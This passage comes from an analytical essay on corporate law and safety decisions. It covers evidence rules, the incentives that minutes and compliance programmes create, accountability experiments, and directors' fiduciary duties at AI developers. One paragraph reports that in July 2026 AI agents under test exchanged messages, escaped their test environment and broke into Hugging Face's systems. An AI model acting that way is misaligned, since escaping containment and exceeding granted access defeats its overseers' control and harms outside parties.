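The rule on later safety measures, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, is narrower. It bars a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent or the product defective. If Alder adds a thermal fuse after the fires, the cyclist can't present the fuse as an admission of fault. But if Alder claims that nobody could have fitted one, the cyclist can use it to show that it was possible. Many courts don't extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair,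 so Alder takes a risk if it writes down exactly what went wrong, even though it can fix the battery fairly safely.

Some courts have recognised a *privilege for self-critical analysis* that protects an organisation's frank reviews of its own failings. A federal court in Washington, D.C., applied it to hospital staff reviews in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), reasoning that doctors would not criticise colleagues openly if patients could read the minutes. Other courts have mostly been reluctant to expand it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect the minutes of a ship's safety committee from an injured seaman who wanted them. The court thought companies had plenty of other reasons to review safety, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits. Congress and the states have given hospitals more reliable protection by statute, but most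 other industries have nothing similar.

GM's banned words cast some doubt on the court's optimism in *Dowling*. But a broad privilege would hide evidence that victims need. Without Exhibit 125, Grimshaw would have had to rely much more on Copp, whom Ford attacked as an employee it had dismissed for absences and poor work.

Viscusi proposes a compromise, a safe harbour for analyses that follow federal methods and use the government's value of a life. A company could present such an analysis in its defence, but a plaintiff could not introduce it separately. The protection would disappear if the company had rejected a safety measure that the analysis favoured. This would remove much of the penalty for honest analysis. But a company could use the official value of a life and still get the answer it wanted by assuming that accidents were rare, so judges would need to let plaintiffs challenge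 the company's estimate of risk.

The table below sets out how common types of record tend to affect the main claims under current law.

| Record | Shareholders' suit against directors | Customer's negligence claim | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes showing that the board discussed a risk | Usually help, unless the board knowingly let a violation continue | Help little if the decision was unreasonable | Can prove knowledge, but also a genuine effort to respond |
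| Engineers' estimate of a risk | Helps show an informed decision, but can be a red flag | Helps if precautions cost more than the harm they would prevent | Hurts if managers ignored a serious risk |
| Memo weighing lives against costs | Helps show that directors considered the trade-off | Helps if the figures are sound and support the decision | Can increase the award even if the figures are sound |
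| Internal research finding harm | Hurts if directors saw it and did nothing about a legal violation | Hurts if the company neither reduced the harm nor gave a warning | Hurts for the same reason, often more |
| Candid chats and emails | Often hurt, but shareholders seldom get them before suing | Often hurt | Can hurt badly if they suggest indifference |
| Privileged legal advice | Usually stays out, unless the directors rely on it or shareholders show good cause | Usually stays out, but the facts do not | Usually stays out, but the facts do not |
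| Review written after an accident | Helps show a response to a red flag | Often available to the plaintiff, although the repair itself can't prove negligence | Hurts if it reveals earlier knowledge |
| Chats deleted when a lawsuit was expected | Can lead the judge to assume the worst | Can lead jurors to assume the worst | Can make the company look as if it had something to hide |

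## Whether the law rewards paperwork regardless of the quality of thought

Alder's directors discussed their battery for three hours and Cedar's for ten minutes, yet both companies have six good pages of minutes. If judges treat the two boards alike, Cedar's directors got the same protection for far less work, and other boards have a reason to copy them. This worry rests on four premises:

1. Courts see mainly the written record of a decision.
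2. Courts cannot judge how well people thought, or choose not to.
3. A good-looking record costs less than good deliberation.
4. People who make decisions respond to the legal reward.

If all four premises are true, the law encourages companies to keep better records but not to make better decisions. Each premise is a matter of degree, though. For example, if judges recognised every sham record, a board could earn protection only by thinking its decisions through, even if minutes were easy to produce.

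### Dividing ten hours between thinking and writing

Directors' incentive to put paperwork ahead of thought depends heavily on whether judges can detect records that don't reflect real thought. Suppose a board has ten hours to divide between thinking about a decision and recording it. Each hour of thinking is worth $1,000 to the directors because it prevents accidents that would hurt their reputations and the value of their shares. Each hour of recording is worth $2,000 in legal protection, as long as a judge believes the record. If judges believe every record, the directors do best by spending all ten hours on recording, which is worth $20,000 to them, compared with $10,000 for ten hours of thinking.

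Now suppose that judges sometimes expose a sham, which makes the record worthless. Let q be the chance that a judge exposes a record with no thinking behind it. This chance shrinks as the board thinks more. A board that spends R hours recording has left R/10 of the thinking undone, so its chance of exposure is q × R/10. The value to the directors, in thousands of dollars, is

(10 − R) + 2R × (1 − qR/10).

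The first part is the value of the thinking and the second is the expected value of the record. The total is highest when R equals 2.5/q, or ten hours if 2.5/q is more than ten. The table also gives the results if an hour of recording is worth only $1,250.

| Chance that a judge exposes an empty record | Hours of thinking if recording is worth $2,000 an hour | Hours of thinking if recording is worth $1,250 an hour |
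|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 100% | 7.5 | 9 |

When the legal reward is large, catching a quarter of empty records changes nothing, because the board still does best by not thinking at all. With a smaller reward, the same detection rate leads the board to think for six hours. If directors are also punished for exposed records, and the penalty is as large as the benefit of an accepted record, a 25 percent detection rate works as well as a 50 percent rate without punishment.

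The reward varies with the claim. Exculpation already protects most directors from paying damages for carelessness, so for those claims an hour of recording may well be worth less than $1,000. The directors would then do best to spend all ten hours thinking. The argument about paperwork is stronger where good faith is in dispute, as in a Caremark claim, because exculpation does not help there and courts often decide the case based on the minutes.

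The model also assumes that an hour of writing contributes nothing to the decision, which defenders of good minutes deny.

### What judges see and what they can assess

The premise that courts see mainly the record is largely right for suits against directors, because few cases reach trial and judges decide motions to dismiss mostly from minutes and board papers. It is less accurate when a burned cyclist sues the company, because the battery itself is evidence.

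Directors also control what goes into their own record. In a 2012 dispute over the sale of Ancestry.com, the Court of Chancery criticised minutes that omitted key information the board had relied on, especially since the defendants got "to write the script".

Even honest minutes can mislead. Strine describes companies that paste long sections written before the meeting into their minutes. A tax matter that the board approved after five minutes might then fill two and a half pages, while an hour's discussion of a merger gets a short paragraph. A judge who went by length would conclude that the board had thought more about the tax matter than the merger.

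The best evidence that judges defer to form comes from employment discrimination law. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated an employer's formal structures, such as an anti-discrimination policy or a grievance procedure, as evidence that it had not discriminated, without seriously examining those structures. This deference was most likely when the plaintiffs had little power and when the judge had to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly.

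That second condition matters for company law. Nobody can directly observe why a manager refused someone a promotion, so it is tempting to look for a written policy on fair promotion instead. A director's good faith can't be observed directly either, and it is similarly tempting to look at whether a committee meets every quarter.

*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined who won in the same set of cases and found that employers did much better when judges relied on the structures uncritically. The deference may not have caused the victories, since a judge who already thinks the employer should win may mention its policy as one more reason. The opinions end in 1999, a year after the Supreme Court made anti-harassment procedures part of a formal defence, so they provide little evidence of how judges have applied that defence.

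Delaware's judges are probably harder to fool. They hear company disputes all the time, and shareholders have more clout than a typical employee because specialist law firms often represent them. The judges also check when the minutes were written and whether other documents contradict them. In *Van Gorkom*, the majority found that the chief financial officer's study could not support the conclusion the directors drew from it.

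But a judge can more easily notice that a board skipped a step than that it took the step badly. Mitchell points out that the court considered only the Trans Union directors' procedure and gave no weight to their considerable expertise. Experienced people sometimes reach a good decision quickly, and asking many questions sometimes teaches inexperienced people little. If Alder's directors read the engineers' memo but misunderstood what a 2 percent risk meant, their minutes would probably look the same as if they had understood it.

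Judges could assess more of a decision if they had something to compare it with. In a preliminary paper, Spamann, a law professor at Harvard, modelled when it makes sense to hold managers liable for careless decisions. In the model, the case for liability is stronger when courts can measure a decision against an accepted benchmark, and when no share price or other reliable public signal shows how good the decision was. Safety decisions often meet the second condition, because a share price won't reveal a hidden battery defect. They meet the first only if the industry has agreed on a standard, such as how long to test a cell before selling it.

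### Whether good records are cheap

Cedar's lawyer could write six pages in an afternoon, which would cost much less than three hours of the whole board's time plus a laboratory's fee. So the premise that good-looking records are cheap is true for minutes and codes of conduct.

A complete file is harder to fake. Alder's file includes a memo from its engineers and slides from an outside laboratory. To fake those, Cedar would need several people outside its board to lie, and any of them might tell the truth under oath. Records are harder to fake when people outside the boardroom created them for another purpose, such as invoices, test data and emails about the results. Delaware's 2025 amendments made emails harder for shareholders to get before suing, which increased the relative value of the records that are easiest to fake.

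Compliance programmes raise the same problem on a larger scale. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, noted that American environmental, employment, securities and health care law, among other areas, reduces or removes a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance structure. These rules make sense only if such structures reduce misconduct, and Krawiec found little evidence that they do. A growing body of research suggested that they did not deter misconduct and might be largely cosmetic.

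If that is right, the public is harmed in two ways. Companies spend money on programmes that don't work, and the lower penalties they receive in return weaken a deterrent that might have worked. Suppose an expected fine of $10 million would be just enough to persuade a company to stop selling unsafe batteries. If a training course that changes nobody's behaviour cuts the expected fine to $5 million, the company pays for the course and keeps selling the batteries.

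The research is hard to interpret, however. Companies in risky industries have more reason to adopt a programme, so companies with programmes may have more violations even if the programmes help. A good programme also uncovers misconduct that would otherwise stay hidden, which makes a company look worse. Krawiec was writing before prosecutors published their guide to telling real programmes from paper ones, and judges almost never give credit for a programme at sentencing. The article is strongest as a warning that lawmakers offered the discount without knowing whether programmes reduce misconduct.

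### Fairness opinions after *Van Gorkom*

*Van Gorkom* provides a natural test of whether boards respond to what courts reward. Fischel predicted that boards would start buying *fairness opinions* whether or not they needed them. In a fairness opinion, an investment bank or other adviser tells the board in a letter whether the price in a deal is fair to its shareholders.

A fairness opinion can be true and still give directors very little information. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a typical opinion gives a range of fair prices rather than a single figure. Suppose a bank had told Trans Union's board that anything from $50 to $65 a share was fair. Offers of $52 and $64 would both qualify as fair, although the second would have given the shareholders about $150 million more.

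The law almost never requires these opinions, but they became customary after the 1985 decision. *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) describes them as "effectively mandatory" for the board of a company considering a takeover offer. It also reports the complaint that the banks writing them often have conflicts of interest and an incentive to approve whatever price the parties have negotiated.

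Bowers and Latham (2004), in *Value of Fairness Opinions in US Mergers and Acquisitions, 1980-2003*, tested whether the ruling caused the change. They collected 7,818 merger announcements from 1980 to 2002 and had data on fairness opinions for a little over half of them. In that group, 12 percent of buyers and 31 percent of target companies had obtained a fairness opinion.

Controlling for company size and other features of each deal, Bowers and Latham found that buyers were more likely to get an opinion after *Van Gorkom*. The result was fairly weak, falling short of the usual 5 percent level for statistical significance. They found no significant change among targets, which is odd because Trans Union was a target. The effect was also no stronger for companies incorporated in Delaware. Bowers and Latham suggested that the ruling had influenced boards everywhere, since courts outside Delaware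 had cited it in 90 cases.

The finding about targets may reflect poor data. Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, found that 80 percent of targets and 37 percent of buyers obtained opinions between 1994 and 2003. The samples differ, but the gap between 31 and 80 percent is large enough to suggest that Bowers and Latham's database missed many opinions. Comparing the years before and after 1985 also can't separate the ruling's effect from other changes in the takeover market.

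Some of their other results suggest that buyers wanted information as well as legal cover. Buyers were more likely to get an opinion when the target was large, and less likely when they paid in cash, whose value is clear. They were also less likely to get one in a hostile takeover. If fear of lawsuits were the main motive, hostile deals should have produced more opinions, because they are more likely to end in court.

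Kisgen and colleagues also found that opinions obtained by targets had no effect on how deals turned out, as one would expect if target boards were mainly buying protection. But four in five targets have an opinion, and the few without one may be unusual companies, so the comparison isn't perfect.

The results for buyers are mixed. Buyers with an opinion paid a lower premium, and those with opinions from several advisers paid an even lower one, so the advice may have helped them negotiate. But when buyers with an opinion announced the deal, their shares performed 2.3 percent worse than those of buyers without one, a difference of $23 million for a buyer worth $1 billion. Investors may have suspected that directors who bought an opinion had doubts about the deal and wanted protection.

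Buyers who choose to get a fairness opinion may be doing riskier deals. Bowers and Latham found that buyers got opinions more often in deals where they had more at stake, so it makes sense to correct for this. Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, tried to do so with a large sample from 1996 to 2011. After the correction, fairness opinions did not reduce shareholders' wealth, and Liu found some evidence that they increased it.

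Boards therefore seem to respond to what courts say, although the effect of one ruling is hard to isolate. Their response has probably done little for the shareholders of target companies, whose losses prompted the ruling, but it may have helped buyers, who had less reason to fear the ruling. The custom survived even though Delaware let companies exculpate directors only a year after *Van Gorkom*. Directors and their advisers evidently respond to more than the risk of paying damages. Perhaps they also fear the embarrassment of a trial and that a judge will block the deal.

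### Experiments on explaining a decision

Even if a board follows a procedure only to satisfy a judge, having to explain the decision might improve it. Psychologists have tested this idea on individuals. They distinguish *process accountability*, where people expect to explain how they reached a judgment, from *outcome accountability*, where people expect to be assessed on whether the judgment was right.

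Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of this research to find when accountability reduces people's biases, when it does nothing and when it makes them worse. In a later interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that only carefully designed ones make people more self-critical. For that to happen, people need to know before they decide that they will have to answer to somebody they respect. They must not know what that person thinks, so that they can't simply say what the person wants to hear. They must also not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

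In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates ran two early experiments comparing the kinds of accountability. According to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), process accountability did not make judgments more accurate overall in either experiment. In the first it improved *calibration*, meaning that events people called 70 percent likely happened closer to 70 percent of the time. In the second it improved *discrimination*, the ability to tell apart cases that turn out differently. Each benefit appeared in only one experiment, so neither is well established. People who had to explain their process also used irrelevant information more often, a risk that a board also runs when it commissions extra reports to look thorough.

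Later work found that the benefit of process accountability depends on the type of task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people used several clues to estimate a quantity. People under process accountability did consistently better than people under outcome accountability when each clue simply added to or subtracted from the answer, but this advantage disappeared when the clues interacted. For example, an engineer assessing a battery can add up the risks from heat and age if each contributes a fixed amount, but has to recognise the combination if heat is dangerous only in an old cell.

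These studies compared the two kinds of accountability, so they could not show whether process accountability helped or outcome accountability hurt. Hoffmann and colleagues added a group that did not have to explain anything. In their first experiment, 144 people in Berlin looked at pictures of bugs and estimated how poisonous each one was on a scale from 0 to 50. Toxicity depended on features such as leg length and number of spots, and the features interacted. Participants practised on 25 pictures, each shown ten times, and learned the correct answer after each estimate. One group also had to justify 20 of its estimates, chosen at random, well enough for someone else to reproduce them. Better justifications gave them a better chance of winning a €50 voucher.

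The justifications did not help. In the final test, the typical error was 6.2 points for the people who had written them and 5.5 for those who had explained nothing. The justification group did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the statistical analysis favoured no effect. In a second experiment, 110 people in Basel did a version in which the features added up, the kind of task where de Langhe and colleagues had found an advantage. The typical errors were 6.2 with justification and 5.8 without. These data were about 11 times more likely if justification did not help than if it did.

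Hoffmann and colleagues also scored how much useful information each person put into the justifications. The scores had almost no relationship with accuracy, with correlations of −0.03 in the first experiment and 0.16 in the second, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This may be the most important result for the argument about paperwork. The participants had no reason to deceive anybody and wrote moments after each decision, which makes their explanations easier to assess than the board minutes that courts read. Yet a reader could not have used those explanations to pick out the participants who judged well.

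Writing a justification slightly lowered people's confidence in the estimate they had just made. Such doubt could help a board that is about to ship a battery, but in these experiments it did not lead to better answers.

One reason for caution is that Hoffmann and colleagues paid everybody for accuracy, so all the groups had some outcome accountability. Twenty justifications may also have been too few to change anyone's habits, and many mentioned only superficial features. Still, the experiments suggest reading the earlier studies differently, as evidence that judging people by results makes them think worse. If so, process review could be the better legal rule even if it doesn't improve decisions, because it avoids the harm of outcome review. That supports the business judgment rule's refusal to punish directors for bad luck much more than it supports the idea that making directors document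 their reasons improves their reasoning.

### The case for procedure

Lynn Stout, a law professor, defended *Van Gorkom* in *In Praise of Procedure* (2002). She accepted that directors have little selfish reason to take care, because they rarely pay damages and receive only a small part of what a good decision earns. But she argued that most people are willing to do the right thing when it takes little sacrifice, and that procedure reduces the sacrifice. Once directors have to spend three hours in a room with the engineers' memo, they save almost no effort by deciding carelessly, so even a weak sense of duty is enough to make them think.

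This is a good answer to the assumption that directors will think only if judges can measure their thinking. In the ten-hour model, directors skip thinking to save time for something more rewarding. If the law can make them spend the time anyway, they have little reason left to skip the thinking. Judges would then only need to check that the meeting took place, how long it lasted and what materials the directors had, which is much easier than judging the quality of the discussion.

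Stout's defence depends on the procedure really happening. It covers Alder's three hours but not Cedar's ten minutes, because Cedar's directors never sat through the discussion that was supposed to engage their consciences. It also applies poorly to procedures that a board can buy, such as a fairness opinion, which may be very expensive but take up only a few minutes of the directors' attention.

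Strine also argues that writing good minutes improves the decision. In his account, a lawyer drafts the minutes soon after the meeting, and the directors read the draft alongside the earlier board papers before they meet again. The company's general counsel points them to the most important passages. The directors check whether the draft reflects what mattered to them and consider what they have missed. Strine calls this "a cognitive exercise" that encourages the board to think more deeply.

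Suppose one of Alder's directors asks in May whether a thermal fuse would prevent most fires, and nobody knows. The board may forget the question unless somebody writes it down. If it is in the minutes, the papers for the June meeting can include an answer, and the directors will notice if they don't. The minutes help the board remember, whether or not anybody feels accountable. The bug experiments therefore do not count against this part of Strine's argument, because the participants had no series of meetings and no unanswered questions to follow up.

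Minutes help most with decisions that take several meetings. When a board decides at a single meeting, as Trans Union's did when it approved the company's sale, the minutes come too late to improve the vote. Minutes also help only if the directors read the draft, and Strine admits that nearly everyone in corporate governance has at some point approved minutes without studying them properly.

Strine's evidence is mostly his long experience as a judge, together with court decisions showing that good minutes help defendants. Careful boards probably both think and write well, so the decisions can't show that the writing caused the good thinking. He also warns that the cases that reach court are not typical of how companies make decisions. Still, his practical claim about follow-up is plausible, and it shows that the ten-hour model is too pessimistic because it treats every hour of writing as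 an hour lost to thought.

However, the legal reward is badly designed to produce this benefit. Minutes that list what Alder's directors did not know would help them most. But they are also the minutes a cyclist's lawyer would most like to read, so the company's lawyer may prefer to leave the fuse out of them.

### From the laboratory to the boardroom

Experiments on process accountability probably overstate how much it would improve a board's thinking. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that people in most of these experiments did not know which procedures their evaluator would consider good, so they had to prepare for any objection, which encouraged balanced thinking. In a real organisation, people usually know what their evaluators expect, and the easiest course is to do only that. Directors know this particularly well, because judges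 publish their opinions and law firms turn them into checklists. A board that follows the checklist can point to it in defence of its decision, however the decision turns out.

The tone of a request for an explanation also matters. Patil and colleagues note that changing a word or two can turn a polite request into a demand. In most experiments, people under process accountability expected an interview about how they had made their decisions, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their opinions. A director who imagines a hostile lawyer reading the minutes aloud may instead concentrate on not saying anything embarrassing.

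Studies of working managers are discouraging. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment that simulated a meeting about an advertisement, found that having to justify themselves can push advertising managers toward the style of decision their own colleagues favour. Research staff lean toward numbers and analysis, while creative staff lean toward empathy and personal judgment, so accountability can make it harder for a mixed group to agree. On a board, it might make the finance expert and the engineer each argue more from their own specialty, just when they need to understand each other.

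*A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations*, a much larger study published in *Psychological Science*, covered 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees at one company. The researchers found no evidence that making managers accountable narrowed the gap between the ratings of white and minority employees. They thought a small sample or inattentive managers were unlikely to explain the result. Rating an employee is very different from approving a product, so the study is only indirect evidence about boards, but it does show that a widely recommended remedy can fail in a real workplace.

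In other respects, the experiment may understate what procedure can do. The people estimating how poisonous a bug was could not order another test or call an expert, but a board that realises it can't explain a decision can do both. If Alder's directors found that they could not justify a 2 percent risk, they could postpone the vote and ask for the ageing tests. The main value of having to give reasons may be that it prompts people to find out what they don't know, which an experiment with fixed information can't measure.

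Judging boards by results instead would not stop them from gaming the system. Patil and colleagues describe a survey in which managers tended to want outcome accountability for people they distrusted, apparently because they thought results were harder to fake than effort. The researchers then told the managers that teachers had quietly adjusted test scores under such a system. Liberals mostly blamed the system and wanted to switch to process accountability, while conservatives mostly blamed the teachers and wanted stricter outcome accountability. When the cheats were corporate personnel managers trying to meet targets for promoting minorities, the two sides swapped positions. People's support for process review of directors may likewise depend on how much they trust directors.

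Tetlock's conditions suggest an easier improvement than keeping more minutes or imposing stricter liability. Before the vote, Alder's directors could explain their reasoning to an outside battery engineer whose opinion they did not know and who had not helped prepare the proposal. They would have to anticipate objections while they could still change their minds. A judge could later check that the meeting took place and ask the engineer what the directors had said.

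## Directors' duties and AI developers' safety decisions

Dogwood, a hypothetical AI developer incorporated in Delaware, has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Its safety team concludes in a 40-page review that the safeguards are strong enough for release and estimates a 1 percent chance that criminals will use the model for a major cyberattack. Two researchers disagree, arguing in a four-page memo that the testers gave the model too little time and too few tools, that the real chance is nearer 10 percent, and that Dogwood should test for eight more weeks.

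The seven directors read both documents, question both sides for two hours, and vote five to two to release the model. They also ask for weekly reports on suspected misuse. Four months later, criminals use the model to shut down a chain of hospitals. Dogwood loses $500 million in settlements and cancelled contracts, and a shareholder brings a derivative suit against the directors.

### A dissent that reached the board

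The memo helps the directors under the business judgment rule. The shareholder has to show that at least four of them had a conflict, were grossly negligent in informing themselves, or acted in bad faith. It is hard to call directors uninformed when they read the best argument against their decision and questioned the people who wrote it. By contrast, Trans Union's directors never asked their chief financial officer why he thought $55 was at the low end of the fair price range.

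The directors' right to rely on experts would help them less than usual. They could rely on the safety team for the test results, but the experts disagreed about what the results meant, so the directors had to choose between them. A judge would ask only whether the directors had looked into the disagreement and had a rational reason for their choice, not whether 1 percent or 10 percent was the better estimate. If the judge found gross negligence, Dogwood's exculpation clause would still protect the directors from damages.

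The shareholder might do better by looking for conflicts of interest. A director who also runs a company waiting to use the model could have one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, raised this concern about two new OpenAI directors whose companies are significant OpenAI customers. Three such directors at Dogwood would leave four without a conflict, so the rule would still apply.

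A Caremark claim that the board had no reporting system depends more on the board's regular arrangements than on one good meeting. If Dogwood has a safety committee that meets regularly and receives reports on every major release, the claim would probably fail, as the shareholders' arguments did in the second Boeing case. If the directors saw the review only because the chief executive decided to send it, Dogwood looks more like Blue Bell.

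The other form of the claim is that the directors ignored a red flag. They discussed the memo and asked for weekly reports in response, which is hard to describe as ignoring it. In addition, the memo warned about a risky decision, and judges almost never apply Caremark to business risk.

That could change if the researchers also pointed out in the memo that Dogwood's published safety framework promises tests with a full set of tools before any release, that the testers had skipped those tests, and that state law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks. Directors who voted for release anyway would be knowingly approving a violation of the law. They would lose the protection of both the business judgment rule and exculpation, even if everyone agreed that the chance of an attack was only 1 percent.

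### A dissent that the board never saw

Suppose that Dogwood's head of safety left the memo out of the board papers. The directors would be safer from liability in most respects. They would have relied in good faith on a detailed review by qualified staff, with no sign that anybody disputed it. They could have asked whether anyone disagreed, but forgetting one question is seldom gross negligence. And they could not have consciously ignored a memo they had never seen.

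The claim that the directors had no reporting system would be stronger, as in Teligent, but one missing memo would not prove it. The shareholder would need to show that Dogwood generally let managers decide which disagreements the board heard about.

The head of safety would face a greater risk of liability, because officers must report serious warnings in their own area. But the board would usually control a claim against that officer, and the shareholder would first have to learn that the memo existed. Section 220 does not make the memo readily available, because the directors never received it.

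Directors have some legal reason not to seek out dissent, but it is weaker than it first appears. Directors who read and answer a dissenting memo are about as well protected against shareholder claims as directors who never saw it, and reading it gives them a chance to stop a bad release. A board could require staff to include any written dissent in each release review.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A disagreement between the advisory group and the leaders might not reach the committee, depending on what managers send it and what it asks for.

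This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, staff had noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. On June 27 OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later.

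It is not publicly known whether the board committee heard about any of this before the break-in. If the warnings reached the committee, an oversight claim would depend on how its members responded. Otherwise, the shareholder would have to challenge the reporting system.

### Losses that fall on other people

Dogwood's directors owe their duties to Dogwood, so a decision can be good for the company and bad for everyone else. Suppose a major attack would cost $4 billion in total, of which Dogwood would pay $500 million. The eight weeks of testing would cost $30 million and prevent the attack.

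| Chance of an attack | Expected loss to Dogwood | Expected loss to everyone, including Dogwood |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 million | $40 million |
| 10% | $50 million | $400 million |

By the safety team's estimate, the delay would cost Dogwood six times what it would save the company, so releasing the model serves the shareholders. If everyone's losses count, the delay is worthwhile even at 1 percent, because it costs $30 million and prevents an expected loss of $40 million. A board could therefore do what its duties require and still impose a risk that nobody outside the company would accept.

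If the hospitals sued Dogwood for negligence and won, Dogwood would pay more of the $4 billion, and safety would become more valuable to its shareholders too. The corporate duties therefore protect the public mainly when another law makes the company pay for the harm it causes.

### Why shareholders look for a broken law

Because Caremark mostly concerns legal compliance, safety statutes can matter even when their penalties are small. California's SB 53, a law on severe risks from advanced AI, requires covered developers to publish a safety framework. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about AI systems that improve themselves, argues that this gives the board's oversight duty a basis in statute, so a shareholder no longer has to persuade a judge that AI safety is more than a business risk. But the post acknowledges that failing to file a required report with the state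 does not by itself prove bad faith.

A developer can also limit its exposure by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the California law and European rules. Not For Private Gain called it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the newer document provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". If OpenAI skipped an outside evaluation, a shareholder could probably show that it had broken a promise but might struggle to show that it had broken the law.

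OpenAI presents the newer framework as a legal baseline and the older one as covering practices that go further. Separating the two is reasonable, because a company that risked a penalty for missing any ambitious target would set fewer of them. However, the more ambitious policy gives shareholders less basis for a claim against directors.

The shareholder suits over AI so far fit this pattern. On November 11, 2026, a shareholder sued 13 of Alphabet's directors and officers on the company's behalf in a federal court in California. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), he alleges that they adopted an unlawful strategy of training models on pirated works and collecting people's voiceprints without the consent that Illinois law requires. He cites earlier lawsuits against Google over AI training data and biometric information,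 including one that settled for $100 million, as evidence that they knew of the legal risk. No court has tested these claims. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports a similar suit accusing Apple's leaders of knowingly using copyrighted material.

Both plaintiffs can name a law that the company allegedly broke. Apparently, no shareholder has yet sued over how a board oversaw the safety of AI models themselves. Dogwood's shareholder would have a much harder time without a statute like California's, even though a cyberattack on hospitals is worse than most copyright violations.

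### Private developers

Only a shareholder can bring a derivative suit, and anybody can buy a share in a listed company. The plaintiff in the Alphabet case could sue even though, by his own account, Alphabet's directors and officers hold 54.3 percent of the votes. If Dogwood is private, its shares may all belong to the founders, some employees and a few investment funds. The founders may be the defendants. The employees may worry about their jobs, and the funds may have pressed for an early release or may prefer to use their influence quietly.

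Private companies also publish less about themselves, so their shareholders have a harder time finding the credible basis for suspicion that a section 220 inspection requires. OpenAI was still private in September 2026 but was reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain. Going public would greatly increase the number of people who could sue.

### Public benefit corporations

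Some companies try to broaden what their directors consider by becoming *public benefit corporations*, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Delaware requires directors of these companies to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

If Dogwood were a public benefit corporation, its directors could consider the hospitals' $4 billion problem, not only Dogwood's $500 million share. They could choose the eight-week delay without explaining how it would make money for the shareholders, but they could also choose to release the model. The statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict, and if some person of sound judgment would approve the decision. This test is close to the business judgment rule, so it also protects directors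 who can show that they considered the question.

The public has no right to enforce the balance. Shareholders can sue over it only if they hold a minimum stake in the company, which would exclude many employees with a few shares. The form gives directors useful freedom to be cautious but puts little legal pressure on them to be so.

### OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object after OpenAI made a series of commitments.

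Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the business's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests, so the usual balancing does not apply to these decisions.

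At Dogwood, this rule would stop the directors from choosing an early release to spare shareholders the $30 million cost of a delay. But it would be hard to enforce, because a rule about what people may consider is particularly easy to satisfy on paper. Directors who were thinking about the money could leave it out of the minutes, or argue that revenue pays for safety research and so serves the mission.

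The commitments about who decides are easier to check. The nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee with an effective right to approve the business's actions on safety. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair must not sit on the business's board, but can attend the board's meetings and is entitled to the information its directors receive. That right would not cover a memo like the one at Dogwood if managers kept it from the board.

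These duties concern process, and neither attorney general set a maximum level of risk. But a state can enforce them, which is not true of most duties about process. Disputes over the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, so the state can ask questions that a shareholder could ask only after surviving a motion to dismiss.

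Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies them as "all of humanity". A state official can therefore act for people who own no shares, even if the company lost nothing. This partly fills the gap that ordinary fiduciary duties leave. However, the public cannot force an attorney general to act, and the California memorandum sets no penalty for breaking it.

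Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" and that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since come from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked to delay models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted.

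Kolter's testimony does not identify which models the committee delayed or why. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff, and all its members are part-time. The two delays show that the committee can use its power, but they are weaker evidence that it can find a problem that managers have missed or played down.

### Safety cases as evidence

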